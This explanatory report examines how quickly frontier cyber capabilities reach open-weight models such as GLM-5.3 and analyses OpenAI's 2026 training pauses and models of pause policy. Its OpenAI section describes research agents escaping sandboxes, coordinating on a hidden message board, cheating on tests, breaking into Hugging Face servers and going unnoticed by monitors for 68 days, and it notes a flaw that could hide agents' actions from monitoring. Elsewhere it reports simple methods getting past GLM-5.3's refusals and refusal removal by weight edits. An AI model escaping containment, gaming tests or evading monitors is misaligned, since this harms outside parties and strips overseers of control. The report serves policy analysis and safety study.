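An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses more capability the further such models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. In 2026 the gap was small. Anthropic decided in April not to release Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at building exploits. By about the end of August, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it on one test of that skill.

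### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had let it practise security tasks in controlled environments. The company considered the resulting model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

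Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. If that is the right comparison, the capability went from restricted to downloadable in a little under five months.

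GLM-5.3 looks less capable in other tests. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each requiring many dependent steps, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had started to improve in a similar way with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

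Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized in training helped the model, which could compare the altered program with the original. Memorized code would help much less with a flaw that was already in the original, so scores on planted flaws may exaggerate what the model can find in real software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

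### How researchers measure the delay

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure the gap in general capability between open and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025.

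That method favors open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in 5% of the simulated rankings. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since it equals about seven months of progress at Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year. Epoch adds that its method may still understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

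AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, is limited to computer attacks. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (April). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. In long attacks on AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than another model released seven months before it, so its lag on long attacks was probably longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

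Lyptus Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex on different tasks, put the delay at 5.7 months. The study's doubling time for recent models was also 5.7 months, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

Two newer estimates concern GLM-5.3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier on computer security, according to Kumari. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer delay using Epoch's index of security benchmarks.

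| Measurement | Open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available, January to May | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Lyptus Research, security tasks | Open models in its study | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, security benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
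| Barry, security benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows differ on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. A four-month lag would put it level with the best models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag of six to seven months would put it level with the best models of January or February, which were clearly weaker. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have caught up on some parts of exploit building but probably not across the whole range of security work.

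All these delays are measured from a closed model's release or announcement. The company has usually had the model for some time by then, so the delay from when the capability first existed is longer.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, about ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A criminal can rent suitable servers, but anyone who wants to keep the work on a home computer has to wait longer, until a smaller model is as capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with frontier models within a year.

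### Why nobody can undo a release

OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after an update that made the model flatter users. Z.ai couldn't withdraw GLM-5.3 in the same way because other people now hold copies, which they can share and run on private machines where the developer can't monitor them. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. A developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

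The same permanence has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to an AI company, and no provider can withdraw the model. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. Open models therefore also help defenders, including those who can't get into a restricted programme such as Glasswing.

The safeguards in the weights themselves are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own protected models. When Anthropic altered the weights to remove the refusals, the model's refusal rate on two of three tests fell from above 90% to 2 or 3%, and its general scientific ability stayed about the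 same. Others published altered versions within days of the model's launch.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning people about open models, but government testers found much the same. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models, although it may resist some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open models. The delays for computer attacks don't apply to biology, but weak safeguards would matter in any field where a capable open model gives useful advice.

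### The price of the same capability

After a capability becomes public, it usually gets cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year. They attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

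A benchmark price is not necessarily the price of getting a real task done, and Zhu presented evidence in August 2026 that the price per completed task may behave differently. A buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones:

*price per completed task = price per attempt ÷ success rate*

If a new model costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds a twentieth as often, each completed task costs twice as much. A cheap model may also write far more tokens to reach the same answer.

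AISI's figures show that the savings can be large but vary widely. A run of 100 million tokens in the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. V4-Pro probably needed more tokens per task, so its token price somewhat overstates the savings. GLM-5.2, by contrast, cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 per run but only two-fifths as much per solved task.

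These comparisons leave out tasks the cheaper model can't reliably solve, and those may be the ones an attacker cares about. V4-Pro's low cost of $1.19 is little help to an attacker if the attack stops halfway through the network.

A slowdown would affect some causes of the falling price more than others. If companies stopped training new models altogether, they could no longer replace an expensive model with a small new one that does the same job, but cheaper chips and competition between hosting companies would still lower the price of running existing models. If a rule covered only the largest training runs, companies could keep training smaller models, and most of the fall in price could continue.

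### Wider access and stronger leaders

Cheaper training also spreads a capability by letting more organisations build a model that has it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better chips and algorithms have both what they call an access effect, where more organisations can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, where each organisation can train a better model on its existing budget.

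Suppose a model costs $90 million to train and training efficiency triples each year. An organisation could train an equally good model for $30 million after one year and $10 million after two. But if the leading developer spends another $90 million after one year, it gets a model that would have cost $270 million at the start. The leader can therefore stay ahead while its old capabilities spread, and will usually discover a new dangerous capability first.

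That order is useful because it gives everyone else a warning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that preventing the spread permanently would require very intrusive controls, and that society should instead use the buffer to prepare.

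Defenders used the interval after Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, but they didn't fix enough of them. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000, and open-source maintainers were slow to repair theirs. In November, more than two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, VulnCheck could find recorded fixes for less than 1% of Anthropic's findings. Even if the real share is several times higher, most of those vulnerabilities were still unfixed when attackers gained a capable open model.

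Even after a flaw is fixed, users can remain exposed until they receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaw behind a fix and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in computing per version. The fastest attack took 12 hours.

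The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests, so the $1,000 price applies only after someone has done that groundwork. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

Still, the experiment exposes a problem with finding flaws faster. Attackers can now use a cheap model to find a flaw from its published fix before users have updated. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship. Mozilla can make that change whether or not frontier training slows.

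### What happens if only the leaders slow down

The table shows how a slowdown would change this interval, assuming open-weight developers are four months behind the leaders and both groups progress steadily. The "next step" is whatever the leaders would reach after four more months at today's pace. The months count from the start of the slowdown.

| | Today's frontier capability becomes open | Leaders reach the next step | The next step becomes open | Warning before it does |
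|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months |
| Only the leaders stop | Month 4 | Never | Month 8 | None |
| Only the leaders halve their speed | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Leaders and followers halve their speed | Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 16 | 8 months |

If only the leading developers stop, today's frontier capability will still be openly available to everyone in four months. The developers behind them would also have to halve their speed to extend that to eight months. If the starting gap were seven months instead, the delays would be seven and fourteen months.

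The last column is more surprising. When only the leaders slow down, open models reach the next step on the same date as before, but nobody has tried it first in a restricted setting, so defenders lose their warning. Most supporters of a slowdown want the opposite. The result follows from Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument, because capping the leaders removes their performance effect and leaves the access effect in place.

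The table assumes that followers could keep their speed without anyone ahead of them. If they couldn't, a slowdown among leaders would indirectly slow the followers too.

### Whether followers depend on the leaders

Developers can learn from a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to the claim.

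According to a White House memorandum from April, models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the security skills of an earlier GLM model as a counterexample.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence that followers can make progress themselves. It came out about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai says that it used the same base model for both and got the gains from more post-training, with longer and more varied practice tasks. GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench result, although Z.ai couldn't simply have bought access to that model and copied its answers, because Anthropic had restricted it. Z.ai may still have learned from other American models.

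A training freeze would do little to stop followers from copying today's frontier capabilities, even if they depend heavily on distillation, because the leaders' public models would still be running and followers could keep collecting their outputs. A company would have to restrict access to its models to prevent that. When Anthropic suspended its public model Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, after Washington decided to block foreign access, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Chinese rivals. Restricting a model can therefore slow imitation while also sending customers to the imitators.

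Followers' dependence on leaders matters more for the next step, because followers can't distil a model that nobody has built. If leaders stopped, they would also stop showing followers which approaches work. If followers' speed fell by a quarter as a result, four months of progress would take them 5.3 months, and if it fell by three-quarters, it would take 16. Nobody has measured this effect, and no stop by leaders has lasted long enough to reveal it.

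Chips are the other possible constraint. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. That may limit how far Chinese developers can go, but they have needed surprisingly little compute to follow the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. The model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

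Ordinary efficiency gains over six months would explain only about a twofold saving in compute, so something else must explain the rest. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K2.5 on stronger models' outputs or tuned it for benchmarks. Epoch also calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Whatever the explanation, a rule that banned only training runs larger than GPT-5's would let a developer like Moonshot increase its compute about tenfold.

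The effect of a slowdown on open models therefore depends largely on its cause. A limit in the transformer architecture would eventually hold back everyone, although followers could still catch up to where the leaders had stalled. A worldwide chip shortage would also affect followers, and might hurt them more because they have less money. A pause by American companies would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, and its indirect effect would probably come too late to keep today's frontier capabilities from spreading.

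Open-weight developers can lengthen the interval more directly by waiting longer before they publish. Z.ai's testing added two weeks. A six-month wait would have added far more, even with training at full speed. But the public gets a capability from whichever developer releases it first, so one cautious company achieves little if another publishes a similar model, and several could soon do so. CAISI and AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already overtaken Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Governments have not yet solved this problem either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for security risks apparently don't cover open ones.

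## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 after its models got out of the environments meant to contain them. Both pauses were short and voluntary, but they are useful evidence about deliberate slowdowns because OpenAI published a good deal about what it stopped, what it repaired and when it started again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May. OpenAI was then training several research models with reinforcement learning (RL). Many of the tasks ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. Their activity grew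 until the service failed on 4 July.

OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages as a side effect. Another team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then resumed tests of its models' hacking ability, using weaker safeguards than those on its public products. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

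The main test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In its August investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checks how a model found its answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

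Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the agents' first note, and the company connected the alert to the break-in the next day. The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset, so a limit on model size set just above Sol would not have prevented the attack.

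### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run until smaller runs gave better evidence that the model would behave as intended. According to a later company post, that hold lasted until 28 August.

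The attack was one reason for these steps, and GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model, was the other. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach "Critical" for computer security, the level above "High" on the company's scale. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to better-protected systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

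News reports disagree about the date of this incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story that cites OpenAI's blog, gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India, citing an earlier OpenAI report, gave 20 September. The later date is probably correct. According to OpenAI's October statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started on 20 September. If the incident had happened on 2 September, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing. A reporter could also easily have dropped the zero from "20".

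On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The table shows which activities OpenAI stopped and which continued.

| Activity | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| RL training | Two-week pause for the latest models intended for release; largest run on hold until 28 August | 11-day pause for the most capable models |
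| Evaluation | Halt to the hacking tests from 19 July; longer hold on many Astra tests | Pause for the most capable models |
| Internal use with tools | Halt in research clusters, then a gradual restart | Pause until 1 October |
| Public release | GPT-6 Astra released from 3 September | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Models already on sale | Still available | No reported withdrawal |

OpenAI says the July events did not affect the availability of its products, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August. The evidence for September is less direct, but it suggests that the pause applied only inside the company. OpenAI's October statement describes resuming "internal inference", and press reports of the restart mention no product going offline, although a pause on "inference with tool-use" could literally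 include customers' use of Astra. The pauses therefore did nothing to reduce harms from models already in use, such as fraud or bad advice to people in distress.

### How a pause in training lowers present risk

A pause in RL can still reduce a present risk, because models carry out tasks with real tools during RL, often in many copies at once, and can do damage long before release. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and disabled an internal service before the July tests began. The Press Trust of India reported that the September incident also happened in a training run. In the formula for yearly harm, a pause sets the number of uses to zero for the runs it covers.

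A pause limited to training would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which took place during an evaluation. But stopping evaluations would remove one of the main ways a company learns that a model is dangerous. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with a model designed to work for long periods. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying that tests before deployment are essential but miss some behaviour, which it found by giving the model limited internal access. OpenAI paused that access when problems emerged, built new safeguards and then restored some access.

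The scale of this risk is still unclear. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those incidents may have ranged from trivial to serious, and the total doesn't separate training from other uses.

### What OpenAI repaired

In August OpenAI better isolated the programs that run code written by models, reduced access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

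This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of that activity. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million.

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company also barred internet access during frontier training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

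One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool built into much popular web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since done so. The pause therefore also helped protect people who have nothing to do with OpenAI.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

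Independent checks matter because a model got out again about a month after OpenAI announced its August repairs. The September incident seems to have been much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI responded far sooner. But two incidents are too few to show whether the repairs are working.

### The case for slowing everyone down

Many people in the industry wanted more than pauses by one company. In July, employees of AI laboratories called for a slowdown in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatories according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, testing and understanding what happens inside models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating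 the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, but evaluators slow training only if someone acts on what they find.

Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's August pause. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, she argues that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. However, OpenAI sets its own standard and decides when it has met it. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the company's effort looked genuine, but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

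Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's pauses partly support his view, since they also happened without a common rule. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so another company was harmed before OpenAI acted.

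President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Opponents of national restraint often argue that it would hand the lead to a rival country. Some people also worry that chips would accumulate during a pause and progress would jump when it ended.

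### How much safety the time has to buy

The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) helps to test these arguments. Gan takes most of his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Many people put that risk far lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. His figures illustrate how the parts of the model interact and are not a forecast.

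In the model, the danger at any moment is:

*hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)*

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard. While it lasts, a pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but the current model remains in use and dangerous. The pause therefore has a lasting benefit only if *S* grows in the meantime or development is safer in some other way when it resumes.

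Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this effect. He chose the figure so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a strict safety regime. We therefore can't use his model to test whether extra time makes AI safer, only to estimate how much the risk depends on whether it does.

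The table applies his formula to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, with development then resuming at its old pace.

| What happens during the 12 months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 76% |
| The computing freed by the pause, and the usual safety budget, go to customers | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 40% |
| The freed computing goes to safety research | 15% |

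The third case still brings some benefit because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no computing of its own, such as what a company learns by watching how its existing models behave. The difference between 76% and 15% comes entirely from how the company uses the time and how well its research works.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed limit without delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. In his scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit without any safety knowledge. Bringing it down to the limit requires *S* to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing devoted to safety, *S* grows by at most 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 for the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive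 as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

Under his proposed policy, the laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows the original development path one year late. In the model, computing doubles every six months, so the laboratory has four times as much after the year. It can then match the old pace with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

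But customers would get no service for 30 months, which a company that depends on their payments could hardly survive. If safety research is known to be at least as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory can stop for only 7.5 months and then serve customers while it develops new models. The risk is again 8%, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

The policy also relies on early safety knowledge still working for later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Some of OpenAI's repairs probably won't carry over, because patching a particular flaw reveals little about what a stronger model might find. Better monitoring may remain useful for longer. Gan finds that an early pause is usually best, but if safety research becomes three times as productive and half the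 knowledge is lost, the best time to start is about nine months into the period.

### The jump after a pause

The AI Futures Project itself warns that computing left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. In the scenario Gan models, quadrupling the computing for research doubles the speed of research, so a laboratory that returns to its old share of computing after a year's pause can work twice as fast at each stage. The next table follows from his equations.

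| Pause at the start | Development time after the restart | Delay in reaching the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A one-year pause would thus delay the final stage by only about five months. Chips may accumulate more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI estimated 2.6-fold yearly growth for all AI chips ever sold, and at that rate the same calculation gives a delay of 6.6 months, if normal development still takes 18 months. Gan's model also does not account for the fact that companies might buy fewer chips during a long pause.

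This catch-up reduces the risk of catastrophe in his scenario even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. Moving faster afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the model in use by then is much more dangerous.

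That result rests on the assumption that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt this. People need time to notice a problem, and 68 days passed between the agents' first note and the alert that exposed them. If capability had been growing twice as fast, the models could have advanced twice as far in that time. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

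A rule for what happens after the pause would reduce this problem. Gan's policy requires the laboratory to return to its old pace and spend the extra computing on safety. OpenAI's August plan requires more monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour, but sets no limit on the speed of training once OpenAI meets those conditions.

Pauses as short as OpenAI's lead to only a tiny jump in progress when training resumes. If computing doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days, which would make research about 2% faster. Permanent monitoring probably slows the company more, because its 20% overhead uses up about seven weeks of computing growth for the work it covers.

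### How long rivals could keep an agreement

Growing stocks of chips cause a different problem if two countries agree to pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between their models stays the same. But each gains computing power every month, so it could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. If the follower broke it at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After one year of the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

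The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a violation and respond. To work out when this would end the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the leader catches the follower in time, both return to the race. With a probability *p* of getting caught, cheating is worth on average:

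*3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 3.2 − 2.2p*

This equals 2.5, the value of cooperating, when *p* is about 32%, so inspectors need only a one-in-three chance of catching a violation in time to make it unattractive. But as the time available shrinks, they have to work faster to keep that chance, which costs more. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin.

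Gan had no evidence for choosing these values, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. But whatever the exact numbers, a country can break out faster after a long pause than after a short one, as long as chips accumulate. When Gan makes computing double every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9, which suggests that an agreement limiting new chips as well as training could last longer. In the model, verified safety research by both sides also extends cooperation from the original 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

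The benefit of such an agreement depends heavily on what happens when it ends. If the first country to reach the final stage also removes the danger from the other's AI, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe, compared with 80% in a race. If the other country continues to the final stage independently, the risk is 79% with the pause and 99% in a race. Gan's main results use the first assumption, which is optimistic.

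In his scenario, a leading country that stopped alone would stay ahead for about 12 months, because the follower would have less to copy as it caught up. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement and could be too high, but an 11-day pause would use about 3% of it. The fear of losing the lead to a rival country is therefore a weak argument against pauses like OpenAI's, but a much stronger one against a country stopping alone for a year. A company has less time to spare than a country, since its nearest competitor may be only weeks behind.
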